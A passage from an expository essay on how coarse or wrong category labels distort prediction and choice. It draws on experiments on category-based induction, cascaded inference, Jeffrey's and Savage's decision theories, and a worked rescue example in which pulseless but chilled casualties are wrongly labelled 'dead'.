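| Full rule | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Likeliest category only | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Label screens off temperature | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Both shortcuts | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ignoring temperature does most of the damage here. With other numbers, ignoring the less likely category could do more.

If an agent considers only the more likely of two categories, the error in its prediction equals the probability of the other category times the difference between the two categories' predictions. In the table this is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08. The error is zero if both categories lead to the same prediction, however uncertain the agent is about the category. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* illustrates this with a half-covered object on a desk that could be a pen or a pencil. Which one it is matters to someone who has to sign a legal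 document, but not to someone who wants to jot down a note.

The screening-off assumption is harmless when it is true, as it is for colour and shape in Davis's factory. It is false for the label "pulseless", because temperature still matters among people without a pulse. Some trained networks have this assumption built in, since their later steps receive only a layer of labelled concepts.

### A camera and two casualties

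A wrong label can also distort an agent's beliefs about things other than the labeled case. Suppose a pulse reading leaves a 0.2 chance that a casualty is alive, and the agent then points a camera at the casualty to look for movement. The camera has a 0.05 chance of being faulty. A working camera reports movement with probability 0.3 if the person is alive and 0.01 if the person is dead, while a faulty one reports it with probability 0.5 in either case.

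The camera reports movement. There are four ways this could have happened, and multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each.

| | Camera working | Camera faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty alive | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.0570 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0050 |
| Casualty dead | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0076 | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0200 |

The four chances add up to 0.0896. The two cases in which the casualty is alive make up 0.0620 of this, so an agent with a soft label raises its probability that the casualty is alive from 0.2 to 0.0620 / 0.0896 = 0.69. The two cases in which the camera is faulty make up 0.0250, so the agent raises its probability of a fault from 0.05 to 0.28.

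Suppose another agent turned the pulse reading into the hard label "dead" before it used the camera. It gives life a probability of 0, which no report can raise, because updating multiplies the probability and the result is still 0. This is one reason why some labels persist through learning. The agent still has to explain the reported movement. If the person is dead, the probability that the camera works and reports movement is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the probability that it is faulty and reports movement is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0250. The probability of a fault therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.0250 / 0.0345 = 0.72.

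The prediction rule explains the difference between 0.28 and 0.72. After the report, the chance of a fault is 0.08 if the casualty is alive and 0.72 if the casualty is dead. The agent with the soft label weights these by 0.69 and 0.31, and gets 0.28. The agent with the hard label uses only the figure for a dead casualty, and gets 0.72. It attributes the reported movement to a camera fault because it has ruled out the best explanation, that the casualty moved.

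Next, both agents point the same camera at a second casualty with the same pulse reading, and it again reports movement. The example assumes that a faulty camera stays faulty and that neither agent has yet stored a hard label for this casualty. Both agents start from a 0.2 chance that the casualty is alive, but they trust the camera to different degrees, so the first agent's estimate rises to 0.38 and the second's to only 0.23. The second agent's estimate is too low because it mislabelled the first casualty and then drew a conclusion about the camera, not because it made a new mistake about the second casualty.

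Even the first agent gives the second casualty a lower chance of being alive than the 0.69 it gave the first. When only one casualty in five is likely to be alive, a working camera reports movement about 7 percent of the time, so two reports in a row are a sign of a fault. The agent should also lower its estimate for the first casualty to 0.38, since the evidence about the two people is now the same, but an agent with a hard label can't make this correction because it has no estimate to lower.

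The hard label might have been true, since the first casualty had a 0.8 chance of being dead. If the casualty was dead, 0.72 was the right probability of a camera fault. The agent's mistake was to treat a 0.2 chance of life as 0. If the pulse reading had left only a one-in-a-thousand chance of life, an agent with a soft label would also have given the camera a 0.72 chance of being faulty, and the hard label would have done almost no harm.

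A soft label can lose information too. Suppose a technician later inspects the camera. If it was working, the first casualty's chance of being alive, given the first report, should rise from 0.69 to 0.88. If it was faulty, the report was worthless and the chance should return to 0.2. An agent that stored only 0.69 can't make either correction, because it has no record of how much that number depended on the camera.

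### How people predict from uncertain categories

*Reasoning with uncertain categories*, by Murphy, Chen and Ross, describes experiments testing Anderson's 1991 proposal that people weight each possible category by its probability when they make predictions. In a 1994 paper, Murphy and Ross changed the features of the less likely category, which should have changed people's predictions but generally didn't. Later experiments found that changing the features of the most likely category did change them.

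In one short story used in this work, a person entering a house was probably an estate agent but possibly a burglar, and readers tended to ignore the burglar possibility when they predicted what the person would do. *Category-based predictions* (1996) reports that people used a single category even when the experimenters emphasised the uncertainty. They used more than one in limited circumstances, when the feature they had to predict was associated with the less likely category. Using more than one category for one prediction did not lead them to do so for the next.

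Those early experiments had a weakness, because researchers inferred that people ignored a category from the absence of an effect. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, introduced a method that can classify each answer separately. Participants look at drawings by several children and predict a feature of a new drawing. In one version, Federico has drawn seven squares, four striped and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four squares, all black. (The patterns stand for the colours that participants saw.) Participants are asked which child probably drew a newly found square, and whether it is striped or black.

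Federico is more likely to be the artist, with a probability of 7/11. Someone who considers only his squares will predict stripes, because four are striped and three are black. Weighting both children by their probabilities gives black a probability of 7/11 × 3/7 + 4/11 × 1 = 7/11, or 0.64, so black is the better answer. Participants gave Federico a probability of about 65 percent, so they must have noticed that Cyrus drew squares too. But only 30 percent of their answers to problems of this kind used both children. Of 47 participants, 22 consistently used one child and 7 consistently used both.

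The 30 percent may be too high, because people who miscount the shapes can reach the better answer by accident. Murphy and colleagues estimated how often this happens by changing the second child's drawings so that they no longer supported that answer. People still gave it 12 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary drawings. The researchers concluded that about a quarter of answers in such experiments really combine the categories.

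People can do the arithmetic needed to consider more than one category. When Murphy and Ross asked participants to write down a probability for every child, not just the most likely one, 87 percent of answers used both relevant children. Murphy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 48 people, randomly assigned to the two kinds of question. The share was 34 percent for the usual question, which asked only about the most likely child, and 69 percent for the question about every child. But telling people the probabilities did not appear to help. Participants who read that a drawing was 67 percent likely to be Jordan's and 33 percent likely to be Adam's used both children in 32 percent of answers, compared with 47 percent for the usual question. With 15 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

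Murphy and colleagues think that people keep a category's probability in working memory while making a prediction if they worked it out themselves, but not if they only read it. If this is right, a rescuer who receives a report marked "80 percent likely dead" may still reason as though it said "dead". Asking the rescuer to estimate the chances that the casualty is dead and alive might work better, though these experiments did not test decisions about casualties.

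People often relied on one category even when they had no reason to prefer it. In an experiment with 16 participants, two children were equally likely to have drawn the new figure, and most participants correctly gave each child a 50 percent chance. Participants took both children into account in 48 percent of answers, about the same as when one child was more likely to have drawn it. In the rest, they picked one child and predicted that child's most typical feature. When one child's drawings were printed above the other's, 14 of the 16 participants favoured the child at the top.

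A question about an unlikely category can make predictions worse. In another experiment, people estimated the probability that a particular child had drawn a figure, then predicted the figure's shape. The experimenters told them that naming a child was not a hint. When the question named the less likely child, the share of answers that followed that child's drawings alone rose from 7 to 57 percent. Some questions named a child who had never drawn anything of the relevant kind. Participants gave this child an average probability of 2 percent, but more than half of their predictions then followed the child's drawings.

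Murphy and colleagues tested whether people know the right method but forget to use it. They showed 20 participants written explanations of how to make the prediction and asked them to choose one. Of 40 choices, 18 were for reasoning from the most likely child and 14 were for combining the two. Many participants therefore rejected the correct reasoning even when they were shown it.

The same experiment suggests that people are less inclined to assume that the details add nothing once the label is known. One child, Anna, had drawn more rectangles than anything else, but most of her dotted figures were squares. A person who used only the label "Anna" would predict that a new dotted figure was a rectangle. In questions of this type, 68 percent of choices were consistent with looking at the child's figures that shared the known feature, and 23 percent with going by the child's most common shape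 overall. However, participants could see all the drawings. A rescuer who has only the word "dead" in a log can't look up the casualty's temperature and has to rely on the label.

Papadopoulos, Hayes and Newell disputed this account in 2011, arguing that people in these experiments ignore the categories altogether and count similar objects across the display. To predict the colour of a square, for example, people would count black squares and striped squares regardless of who drew them. In the Federico problem, this strategy gives the same answer as the full rule. In one of their experiments, 98 percent of predictions fitted it.

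Murphy and colleagues could not explain why their own results were so different. The two laboratories had used different numbers of categories, different drawings, and students in different countries. Ignoring the categories does not explain why some people picked one of two equally likely children and then followed that child's drawings. Perhaps people use whichever grouping makes the display easiest to search. But people can count similar objects only while the objects are in front of them, and they usually aren't when someone relies on a stored label.

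### Conclusions drawn from unreliable reports

The prediction rule also applies when the uncertain "category" is an event that the agent has only heard about. Psychologists call this multistage or cascaded inference, because the agent must infer what happened before inferring anything further. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) gives the example of a doctor who taps a patient's chest, infers the condition of the lungs from the sound, and then uses that condition to diagnose a disease.

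*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) tested 22 American soldiers who had just trained to interpret images. They saw a description of two urns, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue in the same proportion. A coin toss decided which urn the balls came from. An agent who sometimes lied then reported the colours, and the soldiers stated the odds on the likelier urn.

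Suppose one urn is 95 percent red and the other 5 percent red, and the agent, who tells the truth 60 percent of the time, reports a single red ball. If the report were certain to be true, the odds on the mostly red urn would be 19 to 1. But the ball may have been blue. The probability of the report is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 for the mostly red urn and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41 for the other, so the correct odds are only 1.44 to 1.

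Most of the soldiers said they worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. In this example that would give 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 to 1. For an agent who told the truth half the time, it would give 9.5 to 1, although such reports carry no information and the odds should be even. Multiplying by the reliability weakens the conclusion but ignores the possibility that the report is false, in which case the ball points to the other urn.

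Johnson's data fitted this account. The soldiers' odds had an average correlation of 0.31 with the correct odds, but 0.80 with a rule that took the odds each soldier had given for a perfectly reliable agent and multiplied them by the actual agent's reliability. The soldiers usually gave odds less extreme than 11.4 to 1 because they were too cautious about what the balls showed, even when the reports were certain. This caution partly cancelled the error from multiplying by reliability, but at 60 percent reliability their odds were still generally too high.

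In their review of studies of cascaded inference, Slovic and colleagues found the same tendency for people to draw consistently more extreme conclusions than the evidence justified. They attributed this to a "best guess" strategy that doesn't adjust for unreliable data. That doesn't quite describe Johnson's soldiers, who lowered their odds each time reliability fell. So lowering confidence in a label is not enough to make the later prediction right. The agent also has to work out what would follow if the label were false.

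### Estimates that follow an earlier judgement

A label can distort an agent's view of the evidence that led to it. In *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, Luu and Stocker (2018) briefly showed people an array of lines. Participants judged whether its overall tilt was clockwise or counter-clockwise of a marked boundary, then turned a line to reproduce the tilt. When the true tilt was near the boundary, the estimates fell into two clusters, one on each side. People placed the line too far from the boundary, on the side they had just chosen, and the effect was larger when the lines were harder to judge.

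The researchers explain this with a model in which the observer treats the first judgement as a fact. After choosing "clockwise", the observer gives every counter-clockwise tilt a probability of 0. Suppose the evidence follows a normal distribution centred on 1° clockwise, with a standard deviation of 5°. The best estimate is 1°, but the average of the clockwise side alone is about 4.4°. The estimate is therefore biased even when the judgement was correct, because the observer has discarded the counter-clockwise tilts that balanced the large clockwise ones.

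In another experiment, participants didn't judge which side the tilt was on. The experimenters told them, always correctly. Their estimates were biased in much the same way as when they had judged for themselves. People seem to have relied on their own fallible judgement as heavily as on information they knew to be correct. Each experiment had only five participants, and one person took part in all three, but the researchers collected many estimates from each person and the pattern appeared in every individual.

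In a rival explanation, the judgement has no influence on the estimate. To decide between clockwise and counter-clockwise, the brain may give more weight to neurons that respond to tilts slightly away from the boundary, since these distinguish the two sides best. If it uses the same weighting for the estimate, this will also push the estimate away from the boundary. Luu and Stocker accept that their experiments may not rule this out.

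They find stronger evidence in another group's data. That group moved the boundary by six degrees just before participants made their estimates. Participants didn't notice, but their estimates moved with the boundary. This suggests that the bias arises when people make the estimate, not when they first see the stimulus. The participants had not reported any judgement, so if the model is right, people can commit to a category without being asked for one.

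*Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory*, a later paper, describes similar biases in other tasks that involve estimating motion, tilt and number. As its title indicates, the judgement changes how people use the stored evidence, not the evidence itself. If so, someone who ignored the label could in principle still make an unbiased estimate.

An early judgement does not always dominate later ones. In *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021) note that early evidence has too much influence in some perceptual experiments, while late evidence does in others that look much the same. They developed a model to explain both biases as results of the approximations the brain makes when it infers categories and sensory details together.

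### The case for hard labels

Hard labels cause errors, but Luu and Stocker suggest that they also save computation, which could explain why brains use them. An agent that has settled on a category needs to consider only the possibilities within it, and in a long chain of judgements it can discard most of the remaining possibilities at each step. In the example of the children's drawings, someone who settles on one child has about ten drawings to examine, instead of about 36 if they consider every child.

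A hard label also helps when memory is poor. In the tilt experiments, participants made their estimates two or three seconds after seeing the lines, when their memory of the exact tilt had faded. The memory of a slight clockwise tilt can drift across the boundary, but the label "clockwise" is easy to remember. Luu and Stocker calculated that without the label, estimates near the boundary would often have contradicted the earlier judgement. Only about 4 percent of all estimates did, mostly because people had pressed the wrong button. But an estimate can agree with the earlier judgement and still be wrong, and the researchers leave open how relying on the label affects overall accuracy.

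How much memory hard labels save depends on how the cases are connected. Suppose the rescue agent points one camera at ten casualties. Ten hard labels, each alive or dead, take only ten bits. The agent could instead store 21 probabilities: the chance that the camera is faulty and, for each casualty, the chance of being alive if the camera works and the chance if it doesn't. These are enough to correct all ten estimates when the technician reports on the camera. The casualties' chances are linked only through the camera, so the agent doesn't need a separate probability for each of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of casualty and camera states.

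## How a wrong category changes the value of an action

To choose an action, an agent has to turn its predictions into values. Suppose the rescue agent assigns a value of 100 to each life saved, −10 to each treatment, whether or not it works, and 0 to leaving someone untreated. If the agent knows only that a person is one of the 100 without a pulse, the chance of recovery is 0.05, and treatment is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5. If it also knows whether the person is warm or chilled, treatment is worth −10 for a warm person and 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 for a chilled one.

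### The averaging rule

The single figure and the two separate ones agree. Nine-tenths of the group are warm and one-tenth are chilled, and 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = −5. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this relationship the basis of his book *The Logic of Decision*. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, states it in a form equivalent to

V(*X*) = Σ P(*E* | *X*) × V(*X* and *E*)

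Here *X* is a prospect, such as "the agent treats this person", and V is its value. The sum runs over a set of possibilities *E*, exactly one of which is true. The value of a coarse prospect *X* is therefore the average value of the finer prospects it contains, weighted by their probabilities if *X* is true.

The agent gets the same answer however it divides the prospect, a property Joyce calls partition invariance. If it divides the 100 people by hair colour, for example, treatment is worth −5 in each half and −5 overall. Joyce thinks every reasonable theory of choice must have this property, because people never face decisions in which every detail is spelled out. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) point out in *Risk writ large* that even winning a million dollars is a coarse outcome, since illness, a lawsuit or a stock market crash could follow. Someone can still treat "a million dollars" as one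 outcome if its value is the average over everything that might happen next.

So a coarse category doesn't necessarily bias an evaluation. If the agent treats one of the 100 people at random, the average value of doing so is exactly −5.

This depends on the agent maximising expected utility, and some philosophers think a rational agent may do otherwise. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of that chance. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with equal chances of outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. If the agent first merges the two worse outcomes and gives the merged outcome its own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble is worth 4/9.

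Merging outcomes can even reverse this agent's choice. Thoma and Weisberg compare a certain million dollars with a gamble that offers a 1 percent chance of nothing, an 89 percent chance of a million and a 10 percent chance of five million. If each prize is a single outcome, the agent values the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.9901, so it chooses the million. When they replace each prize with a spread of ways life might go afterwards, the values become 0.887 for the million and 0.900 for the gamble, so the agent chooses the gamble. Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg doubt that the theory still justifies ordinary caution at that level of detail, where no option is certain. The rest of this section assumes ordinary expected utility.

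### What the single label costs

Treatment is worth −5 on average and leaving someone untreated is worth 0, so an agent that knows only the label treats nobody. That is the best single policy for the whole group, but an agent that could identify the chilled people would treat only those ten and gain 10 × 40 = 400. The agent that knows only the label therefore gets 400 less utility per 100 people, even though its estimate of −5 is correct.

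The loss arises because the agent must choose one action for everyone with the label. If it sorted people into groups first, it could choose the best action for each group and then average the results, instead of averaging first and choosing once. Apart from the resources sorting uses, sorting first can never give a worse result, and it gives a better one only if the groups call for different actions.

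An agent that takes "dead" to mean "beyond help" values treatment at −10 for everyone. Correcting its estimate of the chance that treatment works from zero to 5 percent would save nobody, because treatment would still look worse than doing nothing. The same correction removed more than half of the avoidable penalty when the agent's predictions were scored in bits, but here it recovers none of the loss of 400, all of which comes from the missing distinction.

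How much the label costs also depends on the price of treatment.

| Cost of one treatment | Best result with one label, per 100 people | Best result after sorting by temperature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 (treat everyone) | 480 | 180 |
| 5 | 0 (treating everyone or nobody) | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 0 (treat nobody) | 400 | 400 |
| 60 | 0 (treat nobody) | 0 | 0 |

When treatment is cheap, the agent treats everyone, including the chilled, and loses only the money and effort spent on the warm. When treatment costs more than 50, it isn't worthwhile even for the chilled, so knowing their temperature makes no difference. The loss is greatest at a cost of 5, where an agent with one label for both groups is indifferent between treating everyone and treating nobody. A lot can be at stake in a close decision, because large gains and losses within the category may cancel out.

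At the original treatment cost of 10, the distinction is worth 400 per 100 people, or 4 per person. If measuring someone's temperature reduces utility by more than that, perhaps because it delays the search for other casualties, the agent does better to keep the single label. This may change if the agent will face the same decision many times and can reuse what it learns.

### When the mix changes

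A category's average depends on its mix of cases, which can change while the label stays the same. Suppose the agent moves to a colder valley, where 40 of every 100 people without a pulse are chilled. The group's average chance of recovery is now 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so treating everyone yields 100 × (20 − 10) = 1,000. Treating only the chilled people yields 40 × 40 = 1,600. An agent that still uses the old average of 0.05 treats nobody and gets 0.

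Of the 1,600 it loses, 1,000 is due to the outdated average and 600 to the missing distinction. Updating the average would recover the 1,000 without a new category. But an outdated average doesn't always change the decision. Treating everyone is worthwhile only when more than 20 percent of the group are chilled, so if the share had risen from 10 to 15 percent, an agent with one label would still have been right to treat nobody, even though the old average was wrong.

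An agent that records temperature can move to the new valley without relearning anything, because its figures of 0 for warm people and 0.5 for chilled ones are still correct. It doesn't need to know how common each group is to decide whether to treat a given person. But "chilled" is also a coarse category. The HOPE score also uses age and how the patient became cold, so if most of the casualties in the new valley were older, or had been buried in an avalanche, the figure of 0.5 might be wrong too.

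### When the action changes the mix

The agent's own actions can also change who is in a category. Suppose it is working in the colder valley and has learned the new average of 0.20. It can treat people where they lie for 10 each, or carry them all to a heated hut first and treat them there for 6 each. If it uses the same average for both options, it values treatment outdoors at 100 × (20 − 10) = 1,000 and treatment in the hut at 100 × (20 − 6) = 1,400.

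But suppose that 30 of the 40 chilled people warm up in the hut before their turn comes, and so lose their chance of recovery. Nobody's label changes, because all 100 people still have no pulse. The average chance of recovery falls to 0.05, so treating everyone in the hut is worth 100 × (5 − 6) = −100, which is 1,100 less than the other option rather than 400 more.

The averaging rule gives the right answer here if the agent uses the probabilities *given the prospect* as weights. The chance that a person is chilled is 0.4 when treatment begins outdoors and 0.1 when it begins in the hut. The agent mistakenly used the same average for the label whichever action it took. It could avoid this mistake without the category "chilled" by keeping separate recovery rates for people treated outdoors and people treated in the hut.

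Separate rates can mislead in another way. Suppose rescuers wear thick gloves on cold days, when more of the casualties are chilled. People treated by rescuers in thick gloves will recover more often, but putting on gloves doesn't chill anyone. An agent that doesn't know the weather and compares recovery rates might choose the gloves because they indicate a better mix of casualties. Joyce reports that Jeffrey's critics, the causal decision theorists, rejected his theory because it sometimes recommends actions that indicate good results without causing them. Joyce agrees that the theory fails as a guide to choice, but argues that causal decision theory still needs Jeffrey's rule to determine how much the agent should want each prospect. In the hut, the action does cause the change, so both theories count that change in the action's value.

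### Utilities attached to a label

In all these cases, the agent cares about the ten chilled people and would treat them if it knew their chances. Another agent might leave the same people in the snow because its utility function gives no weight to anything that happens to a person it has recorded as "dead". If both agents accepted new evidence about recovery, the first would treat the people, but the second would still leave them there as long as it still records them as "dead".

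| Chance of recovery that both agents accept | Value of treatment if any life saved is worth 100 | Value of treatment if people recorded as "dead" count for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 40 | −10 |
| 1 | 90 | −10 |

The first agent has a wrong belief about a category, and a case report or a thermometer reading can change its decision. The second agent multiplies the chance of recovery by 0, so evidence about recovery can't change its decision unless the agent also changes its labels. If it relabels people "alive" as soon as they wake, and values them from then on, waking is worth 100 and it will make the same choices as the first agent. But if an agent has recorded someone as "non-human", there is no comparable event that would lead it to relabel them.

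It is harder to say whether the second agent has made a mistake. On the usual view, as Thoma and Weisberg describe it, value lies in fine-grained outcomes, and a coarse description is only a model of them. The value of "dead" should then be the average value of what happens to the people it covers, including a woman who goes home after two months. But they also mention the decision theorist Edward McClennen's suggestion that an agent may decide where its description of the world stops. The agent would then treat whatever lies beyond that point as a black box and value it as a whole.

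McClennen's suggestion is reasonable for someone who can't look any further. It is less convincing as a defence of the second agent if that agent also holds that a woman's recovery is worth 100. Under one description, treating her is worth 40, and under the other it is worth −10, although both describe the same action. The averaging rule shows that these values can't both stand, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should give up. If the agent places no value on her recovery under any description, its values are consistent, and someone who objects to them needs a moral argument. (How an agent should revise its values after learning a new distinction is a further problem.)

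Attaching utility to a label isn't always a mistake. A couple may value being married in itself, as well as what marriage usually brings, so an average over its other effects would leave out part of its value to them.

An observer who sees both agents walk past the chilled people can't tell whether the cause is a wrong belief or a utility attached to a label. More observations may not settle the question. Joyce describes a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker which shows that the same preferences can fit many different combinations of probabilities and utilities in Jeffrey's theory, provided that the agent's values have limits. For example, one person thinks that a good event and a bad one are equally likely, and values them at 1 and −1. Another gives the good event a probability of 0.75, and values the two events at 1 and −3. The average is 0 in both cases, and the formulas in Bolker's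 theorem turn the first person's probabilities and utilities into the second's without changing any preference.

Joyce concludes that a theory of rationality needs separate rules for beliefs, because preferences alone don't settle what an agent believes. An observer who wants to know why the rescue agent leaves people behind should ask what chance of recovery it assigns them. Some rival theories derive a single set of probabilities from preferences, but Joyce argues that they can do so only by assuming that agents have preferences about an implausibly rich set of prospects.

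### Savage's small worlds

The best-known of these rival theories is the statistician Leonard Savage's. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), a person chooses among acts, each of which has a definite consequence in every possible state of the world. Taken literally, this means a person makes a single decision, how to live, after considering everything that could happen. Savage calls this setting the "grand world" and admits it is highly unrealistic. In practice, people isolate simpler problems, which he calls "small worlds".

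In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible will be worth having only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. So the consequences that seem certain in the small world are uncertain prospects in the grand world.

The states of a small world are also coarse. *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) quotes Savage's explanation that a smaller world neglects some distinctions between states but leaves no states out. *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler, 2012) illustrates this with Savage's example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. In the small world, the sixth egg is either good or rotten. A finer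 version also distinguishes fresh eggs from stale ones, because the guest can taste the difference. If "good and fresh" and "good and stale" each have probability 1/6, then "good" should have probability 1/3.

Savage asks when a small world gives the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. The utility of a small-world consequence should equal its average value in the grand world, and the probability of a small-world state should equal the total probability of the finer states it contains. He proves that the utilities always match if preferences in the small world satisfy his postulates of rational choice. The probabilities can still differ, because he infers them from the bets a person prefers, and those preferences may also reflect how valuable the prizes are in different states.

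Suppose frost and thaw are equally likely tomorrow, and the rescue agent can sign one of two contracts. One supplies a rewarming machine if there is a frost, and the other supplies one if there is a thaw. A machine is worth 40 in a frost, when many casualties are chilled, and 10 in a thaw. The frost contract is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 = 20, and the thaw contract is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Now describe this as a small world in which the only consequences are "machine" and "no machine". The machine has a single utility, its average of 25. For the frost contract to be worth 20, the probability of frost must be 20/25 = 0.8, although the agent thinks it is 0.5. Savage's formula for the probability that a small world implies is

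Q(*B*) = P(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*)

Here *B* is a set of states such as "frost", P(*B*) is its grand-world probability, *h* and *g* are a better and a worse consequence, and E is an average over the grand world. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 40/25 = 0.8. (Savage's postulates need infinitely many states, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.) The category "machine" fails to distinguish machines of very different value, but the error appears as a wrong belief about the weather.

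The figure of 0.8 still ranks the two contracts correctly, as Savage's proof implies. Errors arise when the agent combines numbers from different problems. If it takes the true probability of 0.5 and the average utility of 25, both contracts are worth 12.5 and it has no reason to prefer either. If it uses 0.8 to decide whether to grit a road, it may choose wrongly. If gritting costs 6 and saves 10 when there is a frost, it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 on the inferred probability, but 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 on the true one.

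The inferred and true probabilities agree if

E(*h* − *g* | *B*) = E(*h* − *g*)

for every *B* that has some chance of occurring. In words, the average advantage of one consequence over another must be the same whatever the state. Savage thinks this is clearly true of an ordinary lottery, since the value of a car doesn't depend on which numbers come out of the drum. It is false of the machine, which is worth more in a frost.

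Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he admitted that he could find no practical test for it and called this "ground for caution". Checking the condition directly would require knowledge of the grand world, and Drechsler notes Glenn Shafer's objection that nobody could verify the condition. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer argues that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument that compares their problem to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The comparison is good for Jones's lottery tickets but poor for the rewarming machine.

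Jeffrey's rule avoids the problem by giving separate values to "machine and frost" and "machine and thaw". Joyce counts this as a major advantage over Savage's formula, which is certain to be right only when the consequences specify everything the agent cares about. But an agent can assign them separate values only if it knows that the machine's value depends on the weather.

### Choosing well without the missing distinction

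Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which an agent can choose well despite being unaware of some facts and options. They compare it with a fully aware agent and ask when the choice that looks best in the small problem is also part of the best overall plan. They find two conditions that are sufficient together. The facts the agent considers must be statistically independent of those it doesn't, and the value of an outcome must split into a considered part *r* and an unconsidered part *u*:

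U = *r* + *u* + *k* × *r* × *u*

*k* is a constant, and both 1 + *kr* and 1 + *ku* must always be positive. If *k* is 0, the two parts are added together, and the agent doesn't need independence.

The formula is equivalent to U = *r* × (1 + *ku*) + *u*. Because the factor 1 + *ku* is always positive, unconsidered facts can make the difference between two options larger or smaller but can never reverse it. In the rescue example, temperature does reverse it, since treatment is better than doing nothing by 40 for a chilled person and worse by 10 for a warm one. The value therefore can't be split in this way, and the result doesn't show that an agent can safely ignore temperature. Ignoring the price of fuel might be safe, if it affects the total cost of the day but not what treatment does for anyone.

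An agent can also misjudge gambles by treating linked decisions as separate. According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Savage's axioms don't imply that maximising expected utility is best within a small world unless the gambles in different small worlds are independent. A farmer who insures against drought and separately buys shares in a local grain mill may think each gamble is acceptable, although one dry summer could ruin both the harvest and the mill. An observer may not be able to tell from these choices whether the farmer saw the connection. *Uncertainty from the small to the large* (2021) models two such problems and finds that an observer can infer the agent's beliefs about each one from its choices, but that recovering a unique belief about how they are connected is less straightforward.

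A coarse agent can still have correct probabilities. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) distinguishes coarse awareness, in which an agent lacks distinctions between possibilities, from restricted awareness, in which it leaves some possibilities out altogether. In its example, two people discuss the price of oil. One thinks in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. When the second says that the price is between 500 and 700 yuan, or 75 to 105 dollars, the first has no exact equivalent. The closest statements are "80 to 100 dollars", which is too narrow, and "70 to 110 dollars", which is too wide.

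In this model, the probability of a statement is the probability of the event it describes, however coarse the statement is. The first person can therefore be exactly right about the chance of a price between 70 and 80 dollars, but can give only a range for the second person's statement, from the probability of the narrow version to that of the wide one. Similarly, the rescue agent can know that a pulseless person has a 5 percent chance of recovery with treatment. But it has no category narrower than "pulseless", so if someone asks for the chance that this person is chilled, it can only answer "between 0 and 1".

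Restricted awareness damages probabilities more. In an example from Guerdjikova and colleagues, someone thinks the price of oil can never fall below zero, though it briefly did early in the Covid pandemic. Even the broadest statement this person can make doesn't cover a negative price. An agent that defines "dead" as "beyond help" and applies the word to everyone without a pulse also cannot describe a pulseless person who recovers. Savage allowed people to leave out states they regard as virtually impossible, but recovery in the rescue example is far more likely than that.

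## How the error grows over a sequence of decisions

A rescue agent makes many decisions in a row, and its early choices determine what it faces later. In the morning it decides which valley to search and whether to load a rewarming machine. If it plans to label every pulseless casualty "dead" and leave them, it sees no reason to bring the machine or to spend the day searching the glacier where most of the chilled people are. The wrong label therefore affects decisions the agent makes hours before it finds anyone.

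### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such a sequence is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, a condition known as the *Markov property*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

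Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount factor *g* is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*), which is 10 when *g* is 0.9 and 100 when *g* is 0.99. This number, called the effective horizon, also roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks.

The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

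Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + *g* × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)

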